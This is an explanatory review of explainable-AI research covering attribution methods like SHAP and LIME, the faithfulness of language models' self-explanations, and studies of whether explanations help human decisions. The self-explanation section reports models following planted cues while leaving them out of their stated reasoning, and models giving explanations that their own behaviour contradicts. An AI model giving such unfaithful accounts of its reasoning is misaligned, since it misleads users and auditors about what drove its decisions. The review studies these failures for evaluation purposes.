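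Attributions might work better on real models than a worst-case theorem suggests. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to answer both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. So the failures occur in trained networks as well as in functions invented for a proof, although these networks were small and the questions concerned small changes to each case.

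### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on the relevant inputs. The student with *t* = 1 could ask the university to rerun the model at 1.1. The output would be 1.1 under *f* and 0.77 under *g*, so one query would show the effect of that change.

General questions cost more. To find out whether any change of up to δ in one feature moves the output by at least ε, the tester draws *n* random changes and looks for a response. If the output cannot change faster than *L* per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

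$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for over 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. At the same rate, 20 features would take about 200 million.

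The tester also has to know *L*, and the owner of a black box may not know it. If the model's output jumps suddenly, the tester could miss an effect between the sampled points. As with Günther and colleagues' results, the guarantee depends on knowing that the model's output does not change too abruptly. This hardly matters to a student with one proposed change, since she needs only the answer for that change.

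### Every approximation has its own neighbourhood

Gradients distinguish *f* from *g* at *t* = 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they work for sufficiently small changes. They can fail for larger changes. At *t* = 0.5, both functions have a slope of 1, but increasing *t* to 1 raises *f* from 0.5 to 1 and lowers *g* from 1.25 to 1.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that this is part of a general pattern. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a simple function *g* to the black box *f* around the case *x*₀:

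$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The methods differ only in the neighbourhood 𝒵, from which they draw changes ξ to the case, and in the loss ℓ, which measures the misfit. LIME, Kernel SHAP and single removal compare outputs, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compare slopes. SmoothGrad reduces to plain gradients when its neighbourhood shrinks to a point. Guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little when the network was randomised, does not fit this scheme, and neither does GradCAM.

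Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For a given model, each class of simple functions has a minimum achievable worst-case error. No matter how well an explanation from that class fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least this minimum.

For the student-risk formula and linear explanations, this smallest error is 0.15, because no linear formula follows the max term more closely for all eight kinds of student. LIME at *w* = 1 achieves it, missing by exactly 0.15 for every kind. At *w* = 0.1, LIME almost exactly matches the model for the physics student, but its formula gives a student with no warning signs a risk of about 0.60, while the model gives 0.1. A teacher could use this second formula for small changes to the physics student's record, but not to compare the physics student with one who has no warning signs.

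The bad neighbourhood in the theorem may not be one that anybody cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own result is stronger in this respect, because the failure occurs in the region around the case the user asked about. Han and colleagues draw the practical lesson that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. They also propose a minimum test. If the black box is itself a linear function, a method that produces linear explanations should be able to recover it exactly.

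### Can Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first?

Researchers also dispute what Shapley values show even when they agree on the arithmetic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. They found models in which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of yes-or-no features.

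Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, where both features are 1. Only the first feature is relevant, because as long as it is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. SHAP uses average outputs. The average is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where the first feature is 1, 1.25 over the rows where the second is 1, and 1 where both are. Adding the first feature therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is added before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the second feature raises the average by 0.5 if it is added before the first and leaves it unchanged if it is added after,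 so its Shapley value is 0.25.

Using a single baseline does not solve the problem. If the baseline sets both features to 0, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples with continuous features and a continuous output, so the effect does not depend on sudden jumps.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP scores are misleading and that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that used them. They quote a defence by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who cite SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot prove a method is rigorous, and they are right that it is a poor answer to a counterexample.

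A better defence is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Someone who learned only that the second feature was 1 would rightly raise her estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the Shapley value reflects that. The calculation is faithful to the averages it uses. But a teacher or a rejected borrower would probably misread the ranking as a list of the features that determined this particular output.

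*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the averages, not to Shapley's rule itself. Létoffé and colleagues keep the rule but replace the averages with a function that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get a score of zero. In the two-feature example, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.

This correction also requires someone to decide what counts as the same output. For the physics student's flag, either her low quiz score or her few logins is enough to guarantee the result, so the corrected scores are 0.5 for the quiz score, 0.5 for logins and 0 for forum posts. Guaranteeing her exact risk of 0.8 takes her lack of forum posts together with either of the other two features. The scores then become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so forum posts rank first.

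The correction can also take a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple classifiers, so no score that respects relevance can be fast to compute in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. Their program was then about as fast as SHAP, but the guarantee may not hold for a student outside the sample.

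Its rankings often differed from SHAP's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between their top features ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements. Low overlap means the choice between the two definitions matters in practice, but it cannot show which one a user needs.

### When equally good models rank features differently

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when a model's features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

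If two features carry much the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes when the developer retrains, and one that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

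They stress that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. They propose averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. But a borrower rejected by one particular model needs to know what that model used, and the average may describe it wrongly.

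## Are a language model's explanations of its own answers faithful?

People can ask a language model, a system that replies to text with text, why it gave an answer. Suppose the university pastes the physics student's record into one and asks whether she will fail, and the output is yes. Her teacher asks why, and the model outputs that her quiz score was low. This reply is a *self-explanation*, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. It is post-hoc because it comes after the answer. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it needs no separate program, because the same system produces both the answer and the explanation, and the explanation requires only a few more words of output.

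Words can also express things that a list of attributions can't. For example, "A low quiz score or few logins would each be enough for a flag" describes exactly how the student-risk formula treats her. But nothing forces such a sentence to be true, whereas LIME's coefficients, whatever their faults, come from the model's outputs.

*Chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is a different case because the answer may depend on that reasoning.

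### Inserting a detail

In the main test, a researcher takes a question the model has already answered, inserts a word or phrase, and asks it again in a fresh conversation. The researcher then checks whether the answer has changed and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If the university adds "left-handed" to the student's record and the prediction changes from fail to pass, a faithful explanation should mention that she is left-handed.

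The best-known early demonstrations date from 2023. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the test with single inserted words. Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues that favoured a particular answer, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The problem is older than today's language models, as Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In 2019, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues showed that a trivial change to the prompt could make a model produce two contradictory explanations.

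*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B. The model read that an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave "cannot tell" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "yes" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Few readers would find fault with that explanation, so the researchers had to compare the two runs to discover that it left out the effect of adding "greyish".

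To score a model, they repeat this with many insertions. Let *I* be 1 if an insertion changes the answer and 0 if it does not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if it does not. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(I, M)$$

Suppose 40 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 30 of those 40. The explanations also mention 20 of the 60 insertions that don't change the answer.

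| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not change it | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two cells where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

$$\frac{30\cdot 40 - 10\cdot 20}{\sqrt{40\cdot 60\cdot 50\cdot 50}} = \frac{1000}{2449} \approx 0.41$$

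A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the insertions that matter, and 0 that mention and influence are unrelated.

Atanasova and colleagues had used only the top row, where the explanations mention 30 of 40 influential insertions, or 75%. A model could get 100% on that measure by repeating the whole question in every explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel and Heess, 2024) introduced a correlation to prevent this. Their version measures influence by how far the model's probabilities shift, but companies do not always let outsiders see those probabilities. The yes-or-no version above needs only the model's text, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in the probability version's scores.

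The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often insertions change the answer, and random words rarely do. Suppose the explanations still mention 75% of the influential insertions and a third of the others, but only 40 insertions in 1,000 are influential. The correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.17, although the explanations are as good as before. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a further measure that does not depend on this frequency. They ask the model for explanations of different lengths and calculate how well mentions separate influential insertions from the rest. They tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and larger models were more faithful on every measure.

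All these scores rely on matching words. An explanation that said "it is irrelevant that the building is greyish" would count as mentioning the inserted word, even if that word had changed the answer. An explanation that cited the building's "dull colour" would not count.

### Self-explanations against established methods

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether database records describe the same thing, for example whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are one camera. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods designed for this task. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Each reply contained the model's decision on whether two records matched, an importance score for each field or word, and a proposed change that would reverse the decision.

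To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked features, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. They report the area under that curve, which is small if performance collapses as soon as the top features are deleted. They tested the proposed changes by making them and asking the model again. The table gives the results for single words, averaged over the datasets, with ranges across models and explanation methods.

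| Source of the explanation | Area after deletion (lower is better) | Proposed changes that reversed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.13 to 0.29 | 62% to 78% |
| Established post-hoc methods | 0.03 to 0.09 | 81% to 100% |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.05 to 0.10 | 79% to 100% |

The comparison favoured the post-hoc methods. One of them, Certa, finds its counterfactuals by altering a record until the answer reverses, so its 100% is partly a result of its design. Deletion tests also favour methods that work by altering features. The language model had only one attempt, which it could not check. Still, someone who wants to know which change would reverse a decision is better off with a method that has tested the change.

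The self-explanations were also inconsistent with one another. Teofili and colleagues asked for them with three different prompts and compared how the explanations ranked the fields. The average rank correlation between two prompts ranged from 0.29 to 0.66, depending on the model and the prompts. A new prompt may also change how the model reaches its answer, so some of this variation could be faithful. But when the researchers compared a model's scores for whole fields with its scores for the words in those fields, the two rankings were often almost unrelated.

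Checking costs money because each altered record requires another call to the language model. The hybrid method, Ellmer, prompts the model to give its reasons in all three ways, keeps the features the model names most often, and runs a post-hoc method on only those. The self-explanations therefore only have to be good guesses about which features to test. Ellmer's results were nearly as good as those of the full methods, at up to a tenfold saving.

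### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) examines how the ability to propose such changes depends on a model's size. The study tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on a task like the one about the man sweeping. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text.

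For film reviews, the simplest prompt produced a successful reversal in 3% of cases with the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and in 82% with the 70-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 17% to 94%. Across both tasks, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

Success at this task is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a large model that turns "dull" into "engaging" only needs to know how people write about films. Any competent writer could reverse the classifier's answer the same way. Failures are more informative, since a model that cannot reverse its own answer has given a false account of what would change it. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, also found that some self-generated counterfactuals did not change the prediction. The words the models picked out as their reasons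 largely matched human judgement but did not fully reflect the models' decision process.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to name the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits were then usually smaller, and they overlapped more with passages that people had marked as evidence, which made the explanations more plausible. But the explanations were no more faithful, because the edits did not reverse the answer more reliably. For the largest models, they mostly did so less often than with the simplest prompt.

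### Can a model report on itself?

Some researchers doubt that self-explanations could be faithful except by luck. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adopts the argument that a language model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it produced the answer. This argument is not decisive, because the model reuses internal states that it computed for earlier text, and traces of the decision may be available to it there. Experiments are needed to test whether it can use those traces to explain its answer accurately.

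Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, present the best evidence that it can, at least a little. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Then they took a second record that differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer to the second record, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

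$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Over 7,000 pairs of records, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) objected to such prediction tests because people may predict a model from their knowledge of the world instead of from its explanation. The comparison also answers this objection, because the observers have the same knowledge in both conditions.

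An explanation could help observers just by giving sensible reasons for the answer, even if it revealed nothing private about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7%, or roughly nine-tenths as much, with another model's. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour in training, so this knowledge need not come from introspection when they explain an answer.

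Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The gain was lowest for these moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for predicting diabetes, at about 43%.

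Models also report on their own condition, with statements such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm stuck". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports change when only the wording around the model changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also call a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline, though it did nothing. After models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. After they used a tool with a neutral description, each model's average fall was between 0 and 0.57 points. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, while Claude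 stopped using the tool.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted the description, or the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. In the second case, the lower ratings would be accurate. The ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going in either case, but they would be unfaithful to the model only in the first, and the experiment does not show which interpretation is correct. The experiment also concerns reports of a state rather than reasons for an answer, so it is only indirect evidence against the explanation that the teacher received.

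### Training models to disclose what influenced them

If self-explanations are unfaithful partly because nobody has trained models to make them faithful, training might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, published an attempt in July 2026 with Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both small models by current standards. They turned the insertion test into a reward:

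$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model earned the reward by mentioning an insertion that changed its answer or by leaving out one that did not. For example, in one question Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked why. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation has to mention the secrecy to earn the reward. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions mattered, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the reward only half the time. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

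The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen when the inserted text was random words. On balanced data, a correlation of 0.536 means that mention and influence agree in about 77% of cases, if both kinds of error are equally common. The reported correlations were 0.664 and 0.607 when the inserted text was an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The improvement carried over to two sets of questions kept out of training, where the best score was 0.691.

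The training hardly carried over to a new kind of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A university therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose the influence of random words would also disclose that it had used a student's postcode.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when these models explained their answers, they still failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. An outside model with the same training might detect the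 changes equally well, so the result does not show whether the models were examining themselves.

The paper reports the same three figures, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, for this experiment with opinions and for the reward experiment, so one set may be a copying error. The figures for random words are not duplicated. A more basic limitation is that the researchers determined before training which insertions mattered and did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but may give readers less information.

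Hase and Potts got a similar result with reasoning written before the answer. They rewarded the model gpt-oss-120b when its reasoning let another model predict its answer to an altered question. Their score for detecting the influence of planted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, rose by 35 points, but accuracy on more general alterations rose by only 2. Training on cues that argued for an answer did not help with cues that argued against one.

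### Should researchers test usefulness instead?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. They try to show that each of the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg found behind the tests fails for language models. They argue that researchers should also ask whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them.

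Language models can give different answers to the same question in different runs, so an insertion may seem to have changed an answer that would have changed anyway. Researchers can measure this by repeating the question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

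The objection about sensitivity is harder to answer. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and an explanation that cited the comma would be true but useless to almost everyone. A test based on random words may penalise a model for leaving out such trivial influences even when it reports its main reasons correctly. Mayne and colleagues compared real records because they share this worry. They also note that planted cues no longer reveal much about the best models, which have learned to ignore them, and that Anthropic stopped using the cue test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

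Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may answer from general knowledge and ignore the input. For example, it may still call a review positive after every word that expresses an opinion is deleted. But they concede that the fault can lie in the explanation instead of the test. If the model's explanation is that it relied on those words, and its answer stays the same without them, the explanation looks false. It could still be true if other words were enough on their own to produce the answer, as with the student's quiz score and logins, so a tester should remove features in combination. These objections are good reasons to improve the tests, but not to stop measuring faithfulness.

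The case for usefulness is strongest when people treat the explanation as an argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a language model that lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. She can check each point against the patient's notes, so it does not matter whether the points describe the model's computation. A person who wants to know why a model made a decision cannot check the explanation this way. Usefulness tests cannot replace that check, because Jacovi and Goldberg's example showed that an explainer can improve decisions with arbitrary highlights. Fluent reasons can also persuade people to accept wrong answers.

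Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it" and say that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the university's language model flagged the physics student because of her surname but cited her quiz score as the reason. The explanation might lead her to study more and pass, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the discrimination.

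## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Experiments that compare AI predictions with and without explanations have usually found that the explanations improve people's decisions slightly or not at all, with a few exceptions. This comparison is needed because the predictions may help on their own. Suppose a university gives some teachers an early-warning system that flags students and explains each flag. If these teachers are better at picking out students who will fail than teachers without the system, the flags alone could account for the improvement. To learn what the explanations added, the university has to compare the teachers who see explanations with teachers who see only the flags.

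### The average gain over a prediction alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people classified cases with different kinds of help, and the meta-analysis compares how many cases each group got right. Some tasks are harder than others, so it expresses each difference in standard deviations:

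$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference in average accuracy between the people who had explanations and the comparison group, and *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy among individuals. If teachers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.09 would mean a difference of 0.9 percentage points in average accuracy.

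| Comparison | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone, all studies | 0.09 |
| Against prediction alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Against prediction alone, studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| Against prediction alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

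If accuracy follows a normal distribution, a gain of 0.09 means the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people who had only the prediction. The gain of 0.52 means the average person does better than about 70% of those without help, but most of that gain seems to come from the prediction.

A study's risk of bias is how easily its flaws could have distorted its result. Some studies, for example, did not describe how they assigned people to groups, and some left out more than a tenth of their participants. Studies with a higher risk reported larger gains. In the 17 studies with a low risk, the gain of 0.05 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). These results are consistent with a modest average benefit but not a large one. The "low risk" label is generous, since Haag gave it to studies whose only weakness was the lack of a published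 analysis plan.

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Sampling error could not explain about half of the variation between the results. When Haag removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15%, while the average barely changed, to 0.10. Haag concludes that the benefit depends heavily on the setting, but the figures also fit a simpler reading, in which most settings give a similar small benefit and a few are exceptions.

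An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles had a similar result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions alone.

The type of explanation made no reliable difference either. The average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that these categories are too coarse, because an explanation helps when its form suits the thinking the task requires. A counterfactual may help a student who wants to know what to change, but slow down a teacher who has to sort 80 flags in an afternoon.

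Haag could not test whether the explanations' validity mattered, because most of the studies did not report it. So we cannot tell from the figures whether accurate explanations help very little or whether many participants received inaccurate ones. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods, which have had mixed results in tests of faithfulness.

The meta-analysis also excludes experiments in which people predicted the model's output, and those in which explanations came after the task to help people learn. Its results don't apply to a developer who uses LIME to discover that a classifier depends on the word "Posting", because she is looking for a fault in the model rather than classifying posts.

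### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. The first two used visual puzzles, in which students had to work out the rule behind the shapes in a nine-panel grid and choose the one missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either an occlusion heat map or a few lines of text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

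| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction made the students more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, with no gain in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped when the model was wrong. On those puzzles, accuracy was about 34% both before and after the explanation.

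In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of help. In the third, 80 students answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In both experiments, the researchers chose ten hard questions, of which the model had answered six correctly and four incorrectly.

| Help | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on law-school questions |
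|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | not tested |
| Prediction alone | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

These accuracies combine two kinds of success. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are right, *A* the share of right predictions that people accept, and *R* the *error recovery*, which is the share of wrong predictions that people reject in favour of the right answer. Then

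$$\text{accuracy} = p\,A + (1-p)\,R$$

Here *p*, the share of predictions that were right, is 0.6. On the puzzles, students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.0%. Students who saw probabilities accepted fewer right predictions (75.8%) but recovered from more of the wrong ones (37.5%), for an overall accuracy of 60.5%. The two groups were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes.

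Cohen and colleagues first concluded that fluent explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from errors on the puzzles, but they withdrew this conclusion in their revised discussion. The differences in error recovery were not statistically significant, and adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the prediction did not significantly improve accuracy. Each recovery rate is based on 80 decisions by only 20 students, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

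The low recovery rate may also be due to the difficulty of the puzzles. A student who rejected a wrong prediction still had to find the right answer among the other seven, and students without help solved only a quarter of these puzzles. The probabilities may have helped because they showed which other answers were likely according to the model.

The result for the law-school questions held after the revision. Written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and error recovery from 27.5% to 47.5%. So a model's argument for a wrong answer often helped students see that the answer was wrong. The students were also more accurate than the model, which scored 60%, but the researchers had fixed that score when they chose the questions, so the result doesn't show that students would do better than the model in ordinary use.

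One likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that a law-school question and its explanation are both verbal arguments, which a reader can compare step by step. A reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But the experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, as the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the law-school questions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

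### Predicting who will pass a course

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave half of their 320 online participants a task much like the teacher's. They judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using 12 facts such as weekly study time, absences and previously failed classes. The other half judged from census records whether people earned more than a certain income. The language model GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time.

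For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. However, people followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The mildly persuasive version had a similar but slightly weaker effect, and the increase tapered off with the extreme version. So people seem to have responded more to being given a reason than to how forcefully it was worded.

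Following a fairly good model more often ought to raise accuracy, at least a little. In a task with two possible answers, error recovery is simply the share of wrong predictions that people don't follow. If people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, and the model is right 70% of the time, the change in accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2 \text{ points}$$

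An experiment of this size could easily miss so small a gain. The gain disappears if reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. People with explanations therefore became less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. If following the model more often is beneficial, the university could tell teachers to do that without giving them explanations.

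Explanations in a persuasive style had no compensating advantage. Of the people who received them, 22% to 24% were more accurate than the model, compared with 30% of those who saw only predictions, though this difference was not significant. People also took much longer to decide after reading the most persuasive explanations. GPT-4o is now old, but Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and did not expect the resulting explanations to change the pattern.

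### The record in medicine

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a more encouraging result with experts. They asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. The dermatologists first saw each image with a model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named visual characteristics that dermatologists use and outlined them on the image.

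The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy, the mean of their success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each dermatologist had 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The increase was statistically significant overall, but not among the 25 who took part on site, whose average rose from 84.0% to 86.3%.

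The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the rounds could have contributed to it. Every doctor saw the explanations in the second round, so practice or greater care could have improved the second set of answers. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that they remembered their earlier answers but does not rule out practice. Giving half the doctors the explanations first would have helped to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

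The result is also weak evidence for methods such as LIME and SHAP, because the researchers built their network to recognise clinical characteristics and trained it partly on images that dermatologists had annotated. Even so, its explanations were not necessarily faithful, because the network produces the diagnosis and the characteristics as separate outputs. It can name a characteristic that is present in the image but did not lead to the diagnosis. A dermatologist can still check the outlined region for the characteristic.

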